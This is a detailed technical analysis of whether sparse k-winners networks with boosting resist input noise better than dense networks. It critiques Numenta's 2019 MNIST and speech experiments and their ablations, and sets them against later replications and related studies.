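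Training can also target stability directly. Huang and colleagues added a training objective that keeps the winners for one text ranked above their closest competitors when the text is reworded. Rarely used features then stayed active 8.83 percentage points more often, and the autoencoder reproduced its input about as accurately as before.

Adding noise to the inputs during training is a simpler option. *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* reports that this makes units fire sparsely, even though nothing in the design limits how many can be active. Schaeffer, describing the work on his website, writes that noise also pushes ReLU units away from the zero threshold, so they are either clearly on or clearly off.

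## What did the 2019 experiments find?

In both sets of experiments for which Ahmad and Scheinkman published figures, the sparse networks classified more of the noisy inputs correctly than the dense ones. It is less clear how much of this advantage comes from sparsity, because on MNIST the dense and sparse networks also differ in size, and one partly sparse network performed far worse on noisy inputs than an ordinary dense one.

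### How the tests worked

The networks were small, with one or two convolutional layers, a fully connected hidden layer and an output layer that gave a probability for each class. Ahmad and Scheinkman call them CNN-1 and CNN-2, after the number of convolutional layers. They trained each version ten times with different random seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation of the results.

Ahmad and Scheinkman did not train any of the networks on the noise used in the tests. For the speech networks, they changed the volume, speed and pitch of the training recordings and shifted or stretched them in frequency, but they list no added noise. For MNIST, they chose settings such as the learning rate and network size using 10,000 images held back from the training set, then trained the final networks on the full training set.

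The 2019 experiments tested each network at eleven noise levels, from 0 to 50% in steps of 5 percentage points. The noise score is the total number of correct answers across the eleven levels. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so a perfect score is 110,000. The score includes the clean images and gives every level the same weight. A network that loses accuracy steadily can therefore get the same score as one that stays accurate until 40% noise and then drops sharply.

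In the MNIST test, noisy pixels take a value two standard deviations above the average brightness. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, MNIST pixels average about 0.13 with a standard deviation of about 0.31, so the noisy pixels are about 0.75. Since most of an MNIST image is black, the noise also raises the image's average brightness, from about 0.13 to about 0.44 at the 50% noise level.

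### Handwritten digits

The four main MNIST networks compare as follows:

| Network | Filters per convolutional layer | Hidden units | Clean accuracy | Noise score | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense CNN-1 | 30 | 1,000 | 99.14% | 74,569 ± 3,200 | 68% |
| Sparse CNN-1 | 30 | 150 | 98.41% | 100,306 ± 1,735 | 91% |
| Dense CNN-2 | 30 and 30 | 1,000 | 99.31% | 97,040 ± 2,853 | 88% |
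| Sparse CNN-2 | 32 and 64 | 700 | 99.09% | 103,764 ± 1,125 | 94% |

With two convolutional layers, the sparse network averaged 6,236 errors across all noise levels, about half the dense network's 12,960. The difference of 6,724 is unlikely to be due to chance, since its standard error, with ten runs of each network, is only about 970. But the dense scores vary enough between runs that a lucky dense network could match an unlucky sparse one.

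The sparse networks were slightly less accurate on clean images. Sparse CNN-2 got 22 more images wrong per 10,000 than Dense CNN-2. Sparse CNN-1 got 159 wrong, nearly twice as many as Dense CNN-1's 86, although both numbers are low.

The gap between the two CNN-1 networks is much larger, at 25,737, but it is weaker evidence for sparsity. Adding a second convolutional layer to the dense network raised its score by 22,471, most of that gap, without any sparsity. The two CNN-1 networks also have hidden layers of very different sizes. After pooling, 30 filters produce 4,320 responses, so the dense hidden layer, with 1,000 units, has 4.32 million weights. The sparse one has 150 units with 30% of their connections, or 194,400 weights. A dense network with 150 hidden units would have shown how much of the difference comes from size, but the paper doesn't include one.

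The extra brightness may also favour the sparse networks. When the input gets brighter, many pre-activations in a layer can move in the same direction. A k-winners layer's threshold moves with them, while ReLU's stays at zero. Some of the gain could therefore come from this adjustment rather than from the rarity of chance matches between sparse patterns. This could help explain why Sparse CNN-1 did so well, since its hidden layer is too small and too active for the rarity of chance matches to protect it much. Testing this would require noise that leaves the average brightness unchanged.

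### Spoken words

The speech networks had to recognise the ten digits, from "zero" to "nine". At the highest noise level, the input was a mixture of white noise and the original recording, each at half strength.

| Network | Hidden units | Winners in training | Weight density | Clean accuracy | Noise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1,000 | No limit | 100% | 96.37 ± 0.37% | 8,730 ± 471 |
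| Dense with 50% dropout | 1,000 | No limit | 100% | 95.69 ± 0.48% | 7,681 ± 368 |
| Sparse | 1,000 | 100 | 40% | 96.65 ± 0.21% | 11,233 ± 1,013 |
| Super-sparse | 1,500 | 100 | 10% | 96.57 ± 0.16% | 10,752 ± 942 |

The sparse network gave 29% more correct answers than the better of the dense ones and was about as accurate on clean recordings. This comparison is fairer than those on MNIST because the dense and sparse networks have the same number of units in every layer, with 64 filters in each convolutional layer and 1,000 hidden units.

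The scores are harder to turn into percentages because the paper doesn't give the size of the test set. The whole collection has 65,000 recordings of 30 words. If a third of them are of the ten digits, and a tenth of those are for testing, as is usual for this collection, the test set has about 2,200 recordings and the maximum score is about 24,000. The dense network would then have been right about 37% of the time and the sparse one about 47%. These rough estimates suggest that both networks failed on most of the noisy recordings. The paper also doesn't state how loud the white noise was before mixing, so the test is difficult to compare with noise in a real room.

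The sparse speech networks were also less consistent than the dense ones, with a standard deviation about twice as large. On MNIST, the sparse networks were the more consistent ones. A single sparse speech network could therefore have a noise score well below the average in the table.

Increasing sparsity did not improve noise resistance in the speech tests. The super-sparse network picks its 100 winners from 1,500 units instead of 1,000, which should make chance matches rarer, yet its average noise score was slightly lower. The difference of 481 is only about one standard error, so it may be due to chance, but the results show no sign of the improvement expected from the matching theory. In Numenta's *Episode 13*, a podcast interview about this work, Ahmad said he would like to reach networks in which 98% or 99% of the units are inactive, as in the cortex. The speech results don't suggest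 that this would make the networks more resistant to noise.

### Colour photographs

The evidence is most limited for the CIFAR-10 photographs, which only the workshop version covers. In its abstract, Ahmad and Scheinkman claim better robustness to random noise and competitive accuracy on all three datasets, but give no figures.

Ahmad said in the podcast that, besides small networks like those above, he and his colleagues tried VGG-19, a much deeper convolutional network. They also tried NotSoDenseNet, their sparse version of DenseNet, a network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. According to Ahmad, the sparse networks were as accurate as the dense ones on clean data and more robust to random noise in every case, but he gave no numbers for these results either. A Numenta researcher mentioned runs on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, on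 the company's forum, also without results.

Numenta's published code for the sparse DenseNet lets users make some parts of the network sparse and leave others dense. Each part has its own setting and is dense by default. In the example at the end of the code, the first of the three blocks is dense. In the second block, one of the two activation steps in each layer keeps 10% of its values and the other is an ordinary ReLU. In the third, both steps select winners, keeping 10% and 20% of their values. These may not be the settings behind the results Ahmad described, but any report of the CIFAR-10 result should specify which parts were sparse as well as the score, because a network that is dense near the input and sparse later tests the theory differently from one that is sparse from the start.

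### Which parts of the design matter?

Ahmad and Scheinkman ran four ablations, experiments that replace one part of a system and measure what changes, to find out which parts of the design produce the robustness. All four used networks with two convolutional layers on MNIST, so they don't show which parts produce robustness on speech.

| Convolutional layers | Hidden layer | Clean accuracy | Noise score |
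|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 700 units, winners selected, 30% of weights | 99.13% | 100,318 ± 2,762 |
| Sparse | 1,000 ReLU units, all weights | 98.89% | 102,328 ± 1,720 |
| Sparse | 700 units, winners selected, all weights | 98.20% | 100,322 ± 2,082 |
| Sparse | 1,000 ReLU units, 30% of weights | 98.92% | 70,566 ± 2,857 |

The fully dense network scored 97,040 and the fully sparse one 103,764. Three of the four mixed networks scored between these two. The fourth scored far below both, and even below the dense network with a single convolutional layer.

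The fourth network selects winners in both convolutional layers and leaves out 70% of the hidden layer's weights, so it is sparser than the fully dense network in every layer before the output. Yet it gave 26,474 fewer correct answers than the dense network, which contradicts Ahmad and Scheinkman's conclusion that there is a clear benefit to introducing sparsity at any level.

The pattern is easier to see with the fully sparse network included. Four of the networks have the same sparse convolutional layers and differ only in the hidden layer:

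| Hidden layer | 30% of weights | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| Winners selected (700 units) | 103,764 | 100,322 |
| ReLU (1,000 units) | 70,566 | 102,328 |

Removing weights raised the score by 3,442 when the hidden layer selected winners but lowered it by 31,762 when the layer used ReLU. Selecting winners made a big difference only when weights were removed. With all weights in place, the ReLU layer did slightly better, although it also had 300 more units.

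A forum reply about Ahmad and Scheinkman's paper attributes the robustness to sparse weights combined with boosted winner selection, not to sparse weights alone. The table supports the point that sparse weights alone are not enough, since sparse weights with ReLU gave the worst result. It gives less support for crediting the combination. The convolutional filters in these experiments have all their weights, so the two networks in the right-hand column have no missing weights in any layer. One of them still scored 102,328, only 1,436 below the full design. Sparse weights may add a little when the hidden layer selects winners, but a network can get most of the robustness without them.

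The sparse convolutional layers are therefore the most likely source of the gain. The network that combines them with an ordinary hidden layer beats the fully dense network by 5,288, or 79% of the full design's advantage. But its second convolutional layer also has 64 filters, compared with 30 in the fully dense network, so the extra filters may have contributed.

The network with dense convolutional layers and a sparse hidden layer could help to separate the two effects, but its size is uncertain. The paper lists 30 filters in the network's second convolutional layer, while the documentation that Ahmad and Scheinkman published with their code lists 64. The figure of 64 is more plausible because the documentation's table comes from a script that reads the settings used to run the experiments. If 64 is right, this network has 30 filters in its first convolutional layer and 64 in its second,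 compared with 32 and 64 in the fully sparse network, and the two have identical hidden layers. The difference of 3,446 between their scores is then the best available estimate of how much winner selection in the convolutional layers adds, and is about half of the main reported advantage over the dense network.

A similar discrepancy affects the network with the worst noise score. The paper's text gives the weight density of that network's hidden layer as 0.3%, but the table of settings gives 30%. The layer receives 1,024 inputs, so each unit would have about three connections at 0.3% and about 307 at 30%. Units with only three connections could easily be sensitive to noise, and the poor score would then be little evidence about the 30% density of the main design. The documentation also gives 30%, so the 0.3% is probably a mistake, with the fraction 0.3 written as a percentage.

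If the 30% figure is correct, the collapse needs an explanation, which Ahmad and Scheinkman don't give. It can't be a general failure to learn, because the network's accuracy on clean images was 98.92%, compared with 98.89% for the version with all its weights. Yet their scores under noise differed by almost 32,000 correct answers. This pair is the paper's clearest evidence that clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness.

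### No test without boosting

Every sparse network in the tables used boosting, so the ablations don't isolate its effect. The network that keeps all its weights scored well, but it also used boosting, so it is unclear whether winner selection alone is enough. Similarly, the sparse convolutional layers may help because few responses get through, because boosting spreads the wins over more filters, or both.

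Testing this would have taken little work. Boost strength is a single setting in the versions of the MNIST and speech networks that Numenta later added to its library.

The sparse networks differ from the dense ones in two other ways that the ablations don't test. On MNIST, the sparse networks trained in very small batches during the first epoch. Small batches make each training step more erratic, which can affect how well a network handles new data, and Ahmad and Scheinkman don't report a dense network trained the same way. The sparse networks also used a different k after training, and the paper doesn't give noise scores for sparse networks that kept the same k.

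### What readers objected to

Some of the sharpest criticism of Ahmad and Scheinkman's paper came from a reader in its Numenta forum thread who had compared the paper's tables, figures and code. Ahmad answered most of his points and thanked him for the corrections.

The reader pointed out that Sparse CNN-2 has 64 filters in its second convolutional layer and Dense CNN-2 only 30. Ahmad's reply didn't address this. Leaving out biases, the sparse network has fewer weights in total, about 274,000 compared with about 513,000, because its hidden layer is smaller and has fewer connections. But its second convolutional layer produces 1,024 pooled responses, of which it passes on 300 during training and 450 in use, when k is increased by half. The dense layer produces only 480 responses in total. In use, the two networks may therefore pass on similar numbers of active responses, but the sparse one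 selects them from a pool more than twice as large. This is a good reason to doubt that sparsity alone explains the MNIST advantage of 6,724. The objection doesn't apply to the speech networks, which have equal filter counts.

The reader argued that the dense baseline, Dense CNN-2, would severely overfit MNIST, fitting peculiarities of the training images that don't carry over to new ones. He thought this would make it less robust to noise, and asked why the comparison had no dropout or other regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. Ahmad replied that they had tried dropout, which helped the dense networks a little and hurt the sparse ones. He saw no overfitting, since test accuracy was always high.

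The second part of this answer is not convincing. High accuracy on clean test images shows that a network generalises to more clean images, but the paper's own results show that it doesn't predict robustness. The dropout experiments are a better answer. According to the paper, dropout occasionally made dense networks more robust on MNIST, but the gains were modest and required careful tuning, and even with the best setting the dense networks were much less robust than the sparse ones. The paper gives no scores for these runs, so readers can't check the size of the gap, and it reports no results with weight penalties.

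On speech, where the scores are available, 50% dropout lowered the dense network's noise score from 8,730 to 7,681. The reader found this strange. Ahmad said he wasn't sure of the reason, but noted that the speech networks used batch normalisation and that some people had found dropout less useful alongside it. The table covers only no dropout and 50% dropout, so a milder setting might have done better.

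The paper's chart of accuracy at each noise level was wrong. It showed Dense CNN-1 doing better than Dense CNN-2, but in the table Dense CNN-2 has over 22,000 more correct answers. Ahmad confirmed that an old chart had been included by mistake, posted the correct one in the thread and promised to fix it in a revision. The scores in the table are unaffected, but only the chart shows how accuracy changes with noise, so readers of that version couldn't see at which noise level the sparse networks overtook the dense ones.

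The reader also asked how a network with two convolutional layers could come close to the much larger models that did best in a public competition on Speech Commands. Those models reached about 97% to 97.5%, and the paper gives its own range as 96.5% to 97.2%. Ahmad answered that a smaller network had worked quite well, but that the last few decimal places matter in a competition and theirs had not matched the best score. In the paper's table, the two sparse networks average 96.65% and 96.57%, near the bottom of the paper's range, and both dense networks average below it. The question concerns accuracy on clean data and doesn't weaken the comparison under noise.

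The reader also objected that nobody had shown boosting to be better than the rule that spreads activity in winner-take-all autoencoders, the closest earlier method. Another participant replied that those autoencoders use sparsity only to learn features, which a separate classifier then sorts into classes, while Numenta's network learns the features and the classification together. Later in the thread on Ahmad and Scheinkman's paper, the reader answered that he had built such an autoencoder a few years earlier. He had found that training it end to end instead of one layer at a time made little difference, and neither did the type of classifier. He thought the quality of the features was what mattered.

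A Numenta researcher agreed that the comparison would be interesting. The 2019 tables include only ordinary dense networks and variants of Numenta's own design. So even if sparse activity does make networks more robust, the tables can't show that boosted k-winners layers are a better way to produce it than earlier methods.

The same researcher also wrote that dropout improves accuracy on ordinary test data, while Numenta's method improves it only when there is noise. He said the method would therefore have to beat a dense network with dropout on clean data before Numenta could promote it as a replacement. It did so in Numenta's speech experiments, with 96.65% against 95.69%, but most of the gap arose because dropout had lowered the dense network's accuracy from 96.37%.

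## Does the robustness hold up in other hands and on harder data?

A volunteer who rebuilt the design found that it resisted noise well on MNIST, as Ahmad and Scheinkman had reported, but hardly at all on colour photographs. Studies of related sparse networks offer some evidence that sparsity helps, but in several of them the benefit may come from something else, such as the learning rule, extra units or noise in the training data.

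### One volunteer's re-implementations

The volunteer, who posts on Numenta's forum as marty1885, first rebuilt the k-winners layer without boosting in tiny-dnn, a small neural network library. He tested it on MNIST by setting random pixels to random values. Later he added boosting and switched to Gaussian noise, which adds a random number drawn from a bell curve to every pixel. The Gaussian noise level is the standard deviation of these numbers, and he clipped the results to the range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). His tables in the thread on Ahmad and Scheinkman's paper include these accuracies, in per cent:

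| Network | Random pixels: no noise | Random pixels: 0.4 | Gaussian: no noise | Gaussian: 0.05 | Gaussian: 0.4 | Gaussian: 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98.4 | 42.7 | 98.9 | 94.6 | 88.6 | 71.7 |
| Dropout | 96.6 | 31.8 | 98.1 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 53.8 |
| Batch normalisation | 93.0 | 37.5 | 97.8 | 62.2 | 56.5 | 32.9 |
| k-winners alone | 94.4 | 62.4 | 98.5 | 71.4 | 62.3 | 35.8 |
| k-winners with boosting | not tested | not tested | 98.2 | 95.7 | 94.2 | 74.2 |

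At a Gaussian noise level of 0.4, the network with k-winners alone was 26 points less accurate than the plain network, while the one with both k-winners and boosting was almost 6 points more accurate. The 2019 paper makes no such comparison.

In the earlier test, k-winners without boosting beat the plain network at every noise level from 0.1 upwards, and by 20 points at 0.4. Either the value of boosting depends on the type of noise, or a change in the code affected the results. A code change is plausible because the k-winners network's accuracy on clean images was 94.4% in one test and 98.5% in the other.

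The Gaussian results are also odd at low noise levels. Noise of 0.05 is barely visible, yet the network with k-winners alone lost 27 points at that level. It lost less than half a point more when the noise doubled to 0.1. Clipping may be the cause. If marty1885 trained his networks on pixels scaled from −1 to 1, a common choice, clipping to the range from 0 to 1 turned the black background grey in every noisy image, however weak the noise. The table would then largely measure how well each network classifies images with a grey background. Counting only the losses beyond the 0.05 level removes most of this effect. By that measure, the boosted network lost 1.5 points up to a level of 0.4 and the plain one lost 6.0, but by 0.8 their losses were almost equal, at 21.5 and 22.9 points.

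Results also varied between tests. In a separate Gaussian test at 0.8, the boosted network led the plain one by 8.5 points instead of 2.5, and dropout scored 35.4% instead of 53.8%. He reported no repeated runs or error bars. In the 2019 experiments, the average accuracy of the dense MNIST networks under noise had a standard deviation of almost 3 points between runs, so a lead of 2 to 6 points in a single run is weak evidence of a real difference. The 32-point gap between k-winners with and without boosting is too large to dismiss as variation between runs.

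He judged the design less favourably after rewriting it in PyTorch. K-winners with boosting still worked very well against noise on MNIST, but he found that a dropout layer could protect the network equally well. In his tiny-dnn tests, dropout had done worse than the plain network at every Gaussian noise level. On CIFAR-10 with VGG11, a convolutional network with eleven layers of weights, he put the protection from k-winners with boosting at about 2%, or "barely anything". He posted no tables for the PyTorch versions.

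One person ran these experiments in his spare time, and he described his code as a mess he still had to clean up before publishing it. Still, his results suggest that the effect on MNIST isn't specific to Numenta's code. His CIFAR-10 result is harder to reconcile with the workshop paper's claim of better robustness on that dataset.

### Stability that comes from learning

Learning raised the spatial pooler's noise robustness index from 0.25 to 0.65. Cui and colleagues trained the pooler on 100 random binary images of 32 × 32 pixels, each with 2% to 20% of its pixels active. To add noise, they switched off a fraction of the active pixels and switched on the same number of inactive ones. They measured the share of the original winners that still won, and the index is the average of this share over noise levels from 0 to 100%.

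After the spatial pooler had seen the whole set 40 times, changing 40% of the active pixels had no effect on the winners. The noise kept the number of active pixels constant, so a change in overall brightness can't explain this result, though it might on MNIST.

However, the spatial pooler had already processed the test images many times. When Cui and colleagues switched it to a new set, the index dropped sharply and recovered only as the spatial pooler learnt the new images. Its robustness therefore applied to patterns it had learnt, whereas an MNIST network has to recognise digits outside its training set.

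A high index can also be misleading. Cui and colleagues point out that a spatial pooler that always used the same few units would score well, though its output would contain little information about the input. A k-winners layer without boosting tends towards this state. A test of boosting therefore has to measure accuracy as well as the stability of the winners, because boosting could improve accuracy while making the winners less stable.

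### Sparse weights and extra width

Timpl and colleagues tested sparse weights without limiting how many units could be active. They removed connections at random before training and widened the layers to keep the total number of weights constant. In a network with one hidden layer, the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of hidden units, so keeping 10% of the connections requires ten times as many hidden units. In a deep convolutional network, the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so keeping 10% requires layers about three times as wide.

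The experiments used a network with one hidden layer, as well as VGG11 and ResNet18, an 18-layer network with shortcuts that let signals skip layers. The test images came from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, altered by changes such as blur, reduced contrast and coarser pixels. Each result is an average over three trained networks. As the weights became sparser, accuracy on the altered images first rose, then fell at extreme sparsity. The rise came earlier on simpler tasks such as MNIST. VGG11 had trouble training when only about 10% of its connections remained, because its layers were too loosely connected.

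The result suggests that randomly missing connections needn't make a network fragile. It doesn't show that the missing connections make a network robust, because the sparser networks were also wider. Timpl and colleagues cite earlier work in which wider networks with the same number of weights did better on ordinary test data, so part of the gain on altered images could come from better general accuracy.

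Numenta's main speech comparison kept the number of units the same instead, so the sparse network had fewer weights. A dense network cannot match a sparse one in both units and weights, so either comparison leaves one of the two uncontrolled.

Timpl and colleagues attribute the fragility of compressed networks to their smaller total number of weights, which they call capacity, and not to sparsity itself. This doesn't explain the worst result in the 2019 ablations, where a ReLU hidden layer with 30% of its connections did very badly under noise. That layer had about 307,000 weights, but the best-scoring network, the full sparse design, had only about 215,000 in its hidden layer. The cause must be how missing weights interact with ReLU, or some detail of that experiment.

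They also tried removing the smallest weights after training, without retraining, and robustness started to fall at lower sparsity than with a mask fixed from the start. A fixed random mask may not be the best choice either. In the thread on Ahmad and Scheinkman's paper, a Numenta researcher called choosing the missing weights at random far from optimal. He said the company was working on networks whose connections could grow or decay during training.

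### Winner selection in transformers

Some evidence for winner selection comes from much larger models. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They kept only the k largest activations in each layer's group of hidden units, which numbered 3,072 in the versions they mainly used. With a reasonable k, these models performed about as well as ordinary transformers. They report that the models were also less sensitive to corrupted inputs and to errors in the training data, and that the models' confidence matched their accuracy better.

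This supports the 2019 claim more directly than Timpl and colleagues' experiments do, because it concerns the selection step itself. The modified transformers had neither Numenta's sparse weights nor boosting, which suggests that selection can help without them.

But the ordinary transformers were already very sparse, so the benefit that Li and colleagues report came from making a sparse model even sparser. After training, an average of 3.0% of the hidden units were active in the language model T5-Base and 6.3% in the image model ViT-B/16. Both models were sparser than the last hidden layer of Numenta's sparse speech network, and larger transformers were sparser still.

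The same may be true, to a lesser degree, of the dense networks in the 2019 experiments. The tables don't list how many of their units were active after training. If only a small share were, the experiments compared two ways of making activity sparse, and the "dense" networks were dense only in their weights.

Li and colleagues also measured how often each unit in T5's first layer was active. Over about 410,000 inputs, a few units were active around half the time and 93.5% were active less than a tenth of the time, but every unit was active at least once. This layer had no boosting. It also had no limit on how many units could be active at once, so units didn't have to displace each other to be active and learn.

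### Networks that become sparse because of noise

Training a network to remove noise can also make it sparse. *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* describes an autoencoder with one hidden layer of up to 10,000 ReLU units, trained to reconstruct clean CIFAR-10 images from copies with Gaussian noise added. Other runs used images compressed to 256 numbers each. The more noise the training data contained, the fewer units were active for each input. At high noise levels, the number of active units also became nearly the same for every input, as if the layer had a fixed k.

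Training with noise makes the units sparse because a ReLU unit passes on noise, and so adds to the error, only when it is on. Training therefore gives the units negative biases, which keep them off by default. Every unit was still active for some inputs, even without boosting. When the researchers trained with noise first and then removed it, the units stayed sparse. This did not reduce final performance except at the highest noise levels.

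The paper states that its networks are more robust simply because they were trained with noise. If so, sparse activity can accompany robustness without being its main cause, so a correlation between the two across different networks is weak evidence for the 2019 claim. Testing that claim requires imposing sparsity while keeping the training data the same, as the 2019 experiments did.

It also suggests a simple alternative to the k-winners layer. Anyone who expects noisy inputs can train an ordinary ReLU network on data with added noise, which would give sparse activity without having to choose k. The 2019 experiments show how well the design handles noise that was absent from training, but not whether it still helps when the training data includes noise.

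The evidence that winner selection protects against adversarial attacks has weakened since 2019. According to the same paper, Tramèr and colleagues found that the protection Xiao and colleagues had reported came from hiding useful gradients from the attacker, and that other attacks still worked.

### Standard corruption tests

Researchers now usually measure robustness on benchmarks such as CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which contain test images altered by noise, blur, fog and other effects at five levels of severity. Everyone tests on the same images, so scores from different groups are comparable. Results for boosted k-winners networks on these benchmarks are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026, but recent work on other methods shows how strong a baseline such a network would have to beat.

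*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports ImageNet-C results as mean corruption error, where lower is better and an older network, AlexNet, scores 100. The widely used network ResNet-50 scored 76.7 with standard training and 66.5 with a modern training recipe that includes stronger alterations of the training images. The recipe also raised its accuracy on clean images from 75.7% to 80.7%. The paper's new method lowered the error by a further 5 points. The recipe therefore reduced the error about twice as much as the new method did, without changing the network's design, so a new layer could easily look good if it were compared with a poorly trained baseline.

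Dropout can be a strong baseline on colour photographs too. *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) compares methods on CIFAR-10-C with Gaussian noise at severities 1, 3 and 5. Monte Carlo dropout was the most accurate at the two higher levels, which is notable because the paper argues for a different method. Unlike the ordinary dropout that marty1885 and Numenta used, Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching off random units after training and averages several predictions.

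Yang and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on why sparse activity might help. They measured how much each unit in the first stage of a trained ResNet-18 changed when they corrupted the image. They then switched off either the half that changed most or the half that changed least, and refitted the final classifier on clean images. The network lost much less accuracy under corruption when it kept the half that changed least. This held across 15 types of corruption.

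Both versions used half of the first-stage units, so the difference came from which units remained. Neither winner selection nor boosting measures how stable a unit is under noise, so a k-winners layer will be robust only if training also makes strong responses stable.

### When the ranking depends on training

Even a careful comparison can give opposite answers depending on when training stops. *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) is an example, though it tested a different form of competition between units. Its layers use a fixed, untrained rule based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid simulation in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The rule strengthens or weakens each unit according to the activity around the corresponding point in the layer's input, with no ranking and no k.

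In a small convolutional network tested on MNIST, the rule raised average accuracy under three types of noise from 76.4% to 91.7% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 98.9% to 98.6%. The 2019 experiments also showed a large gain under noise and a small loss on clean images.

Cohen and Gilmore then compared pairs of networks with two hidden layers. They first trained each pair until both networks reached the same accuracy on clean validation images. The network with the rule was then 5.2 points more accurate under noise on MNIST, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.4 to 6.1. They also trained one pair on each of four datasets for 500 epochs and measured during training how much accuracy each network lost when they added noise.

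The plain network became more robust as it trained. On MNIST, noise lowered its accuracy by about 13 points at epoch 10 and by 4.5 points at the end. The network with the rule became less robust by this measure. On KMNIST, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters, its drop in accuracy grew from 2.1 to 6.2 points because its accuracy improved on clean images and stayed about the same on noisy ones. On three of the four datasets, the network with the rule lost less accuracy to noise early in training, but the plain network lost less by epoch 200 to 500.

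The results conflict because one comparison stops training each network when it reaches the same clean accuracy. The plain network reaches that target sooner, so it stops before it has gained most of its robustness. Training both for the same number of epochs gives it time to catch up. Both comparisons are valid, but an engineer who can train for longer would care more about the final result. When deeper networks with ten hidden layers were given equal training, the plain version scored 97.1% under noise and the version with the rule scored 85.2%, though each figure comes from a single network.

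This doesn't show that dense networks would overtake k-winners networks in the same way, since the designs differ. But the 2019 tables report each network at a single point in training, so a dense network whose training stopped early could look more fragile than it would have with more training.

In the same study, the gain varied widely with the data and the noise. On CIFAR-10-C, the rule improved a deeper convolutional network's accuracy by 2.8 to 6.0 points, depending on the type of noise, although the versions with and without the rule had both trained on heavily altered images. On MNIST-C, the corrupted version of MNIST, the rule raised the small network's accuracy from 41.7% to 83.5% when random pixels turned black or white. Under shot noise, which imitates the random arrival of light at a camera sensor, the small network scored 85.0% with or without the rule. Shot noise leaves black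 pixels black, so it doesn't brighten the background of a digit.

This matters for the k-winners results because the noise in Numenta's MNIST test brightened the background a lot. Gaussian noise also brightens it once the pixels are clipped at zero. At the noise level of 0.4 that marty1885 used, a black pixel averages 0.16. Testing with shot noise would be a simple way to find out how much of the k-winners advantage depends on this brightening.

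A simple control also produced most of the gain on MNIST. When Cohen and Gilmore replaced their rule with one that blended a blurred copy of each layer's input into its output, the small network scored 90.9% under noise, less than a point below the full method. They concluded that the noise resistance came mainly from using the input to regulate the output, not from the Game of Life. Cohen has applied for a patent on the method, so this finding goes against his interest. No one has run a comparable test of the k-winners design against a simple blur.

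### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test needs two dense baselines, one with as many units as the sparse network and one with as many weights, because no dense network can match it in both. In the speech network's last hidden layer, for example, the sparse version has 1,000 units and 640,000 weights. One dense baseline should have 1,000 units there, and the other should have 400, which gives it 640,000 weights. If the sparse network beats both, size is an unlikely explanation. The networks should also have the same number of filters in each convolutional layer, unlike those in the main MNIST comparison.

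Both kinds of network need equally careful tuning. For the dense network, this means trying several dropout rates and penalties on large weights. A reader in the thread on Ahmad and Scheinkman's paper also recommended gradient regularisation, which penalises a network for reacting too strongly to small changes in its input. For the sparse network, it means trying several values of k and the boost strength. Researchers should choose the settings on validation images with one kind of noise and reserve other kinds for the final test. Otherwise one network may win only because it was tuned longer on the test noise. Cohen and Gilmore acknowledge that they made many of their design choices without setting aside data for the final evaluation.

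Researchers should separately test the effect of noise in the training data by training a dense and a sparse network twice each, once on clean data and once on data with added noise. If the sparse network performs better only after clean training, the design is useful mainly when nobody can anticipate the noise. If it also performs better after noisy training, winner selection has a benefit that training on noise does not provide.

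To separate the effects of sparse weights, k-winners and boosting, researchers need to test six versions of a layer, pairing dense or sparse weights with ReLU, k-winners alone or k-winners with boosting. The 2019 ablations of the hidden layer cover four of these. They omit the two with k-winners alone, which would show what boosting does. A further test could switch boosting off after training to show whether it helps by training more units or by changing which units win when the input is noisy.

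Researchers should test with at least one type of noise that leaves average brightness unchanged and with a standard benchmark such as CIFAR-10-C. They should also report the share of active units in every network, including the dense ones, and test at several points during training. Reporting both final accuracy and accuracy when the networks perform equally well on clean data would reveal a reversal like the one in *ConwayNet*.

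Finally, each network needs enough runs to detect the effect being tested. Ten runs were plenty for the large gaps in the 2019 experiments, but the full MNIST design beat the version with an ordinary hidden layer by only 1,436 correct answers out of 110,000. Given how much those scores varied, researchers would need about 16 runs of each network for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

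## What does boosting do to what individual units represent?

A unit learns only from the inputs it wins. Boosting changes which inputs those are, so it can also change what the unit responds to. It could push a unit to respond to inputs that have little in common, which would make the unit harder to interpret. But it could also activate idle units, which would leave each unit with fewer inputs to represent.

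### How a boost changes a unit's weights

Boosting lets a rarely active unit win for some inputs in place of a unit that responds more strongly, as C replaced A in the six-unit example.

In the spatial pooler, every win moves the unit towards the input. Backpropagation is less simple. If x is the input to the layer, a winner's weights change by

Δw = −η·g·x

where η is a small step size and g is the rate at which the loss rises with the unit's output. If a stronger output would lower the loss, g is negative and the weights move towards x, so the unit responds more strongly to similar inputs in future. If a stronger output would raise the loss, the weights move away from x.

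A boosted unit therefore doesn't drift towards every input for which it wins. But training also adjusts the weights from the unit to the next layer. If the unit regularly wins for a second kind of input, these weights can change until its output helps with that kind too, and g then tends to be negative. The unit can thus acquire a second role, even if it hardly responded to such inputs at first.

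### Splitting common features and merging rare ones

If boosting makes all units win equally often in a layer with n = 100 units and k = 10 winners, each unit wins for 10% of inputs. No single unit can then represent a feature found in 40% of inputs, so about four units have to divide it among them. A unit that represents a feature found in 1% of inputs has to win for another 9% of inputs as well. Ten such features that never occur together would account for all of one unit's wins.

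Suppose the data contain 100 features and each input contains exactly ten of them:

| Features | Found in | Units needed, one per feature | Units needed, equal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 common | 40% of inputs each | 3 | 12 |
| 87 medium | 10% of inputs each | 87 | 87 |
| 10 rare, never together | 1% of inputs each | 10 | 1 |

Suppose a layer has 100 units, all in use, and ten winners per input. If each unit represents one feature, the layer's entropy is 0.445 bits per unit. If all units win equally often, it is 0.469, which is the maximum. Entropy therefore barely distinguishes the two arrangements, although the first is easier to interpret. Its entropy is 95% of the maximum.

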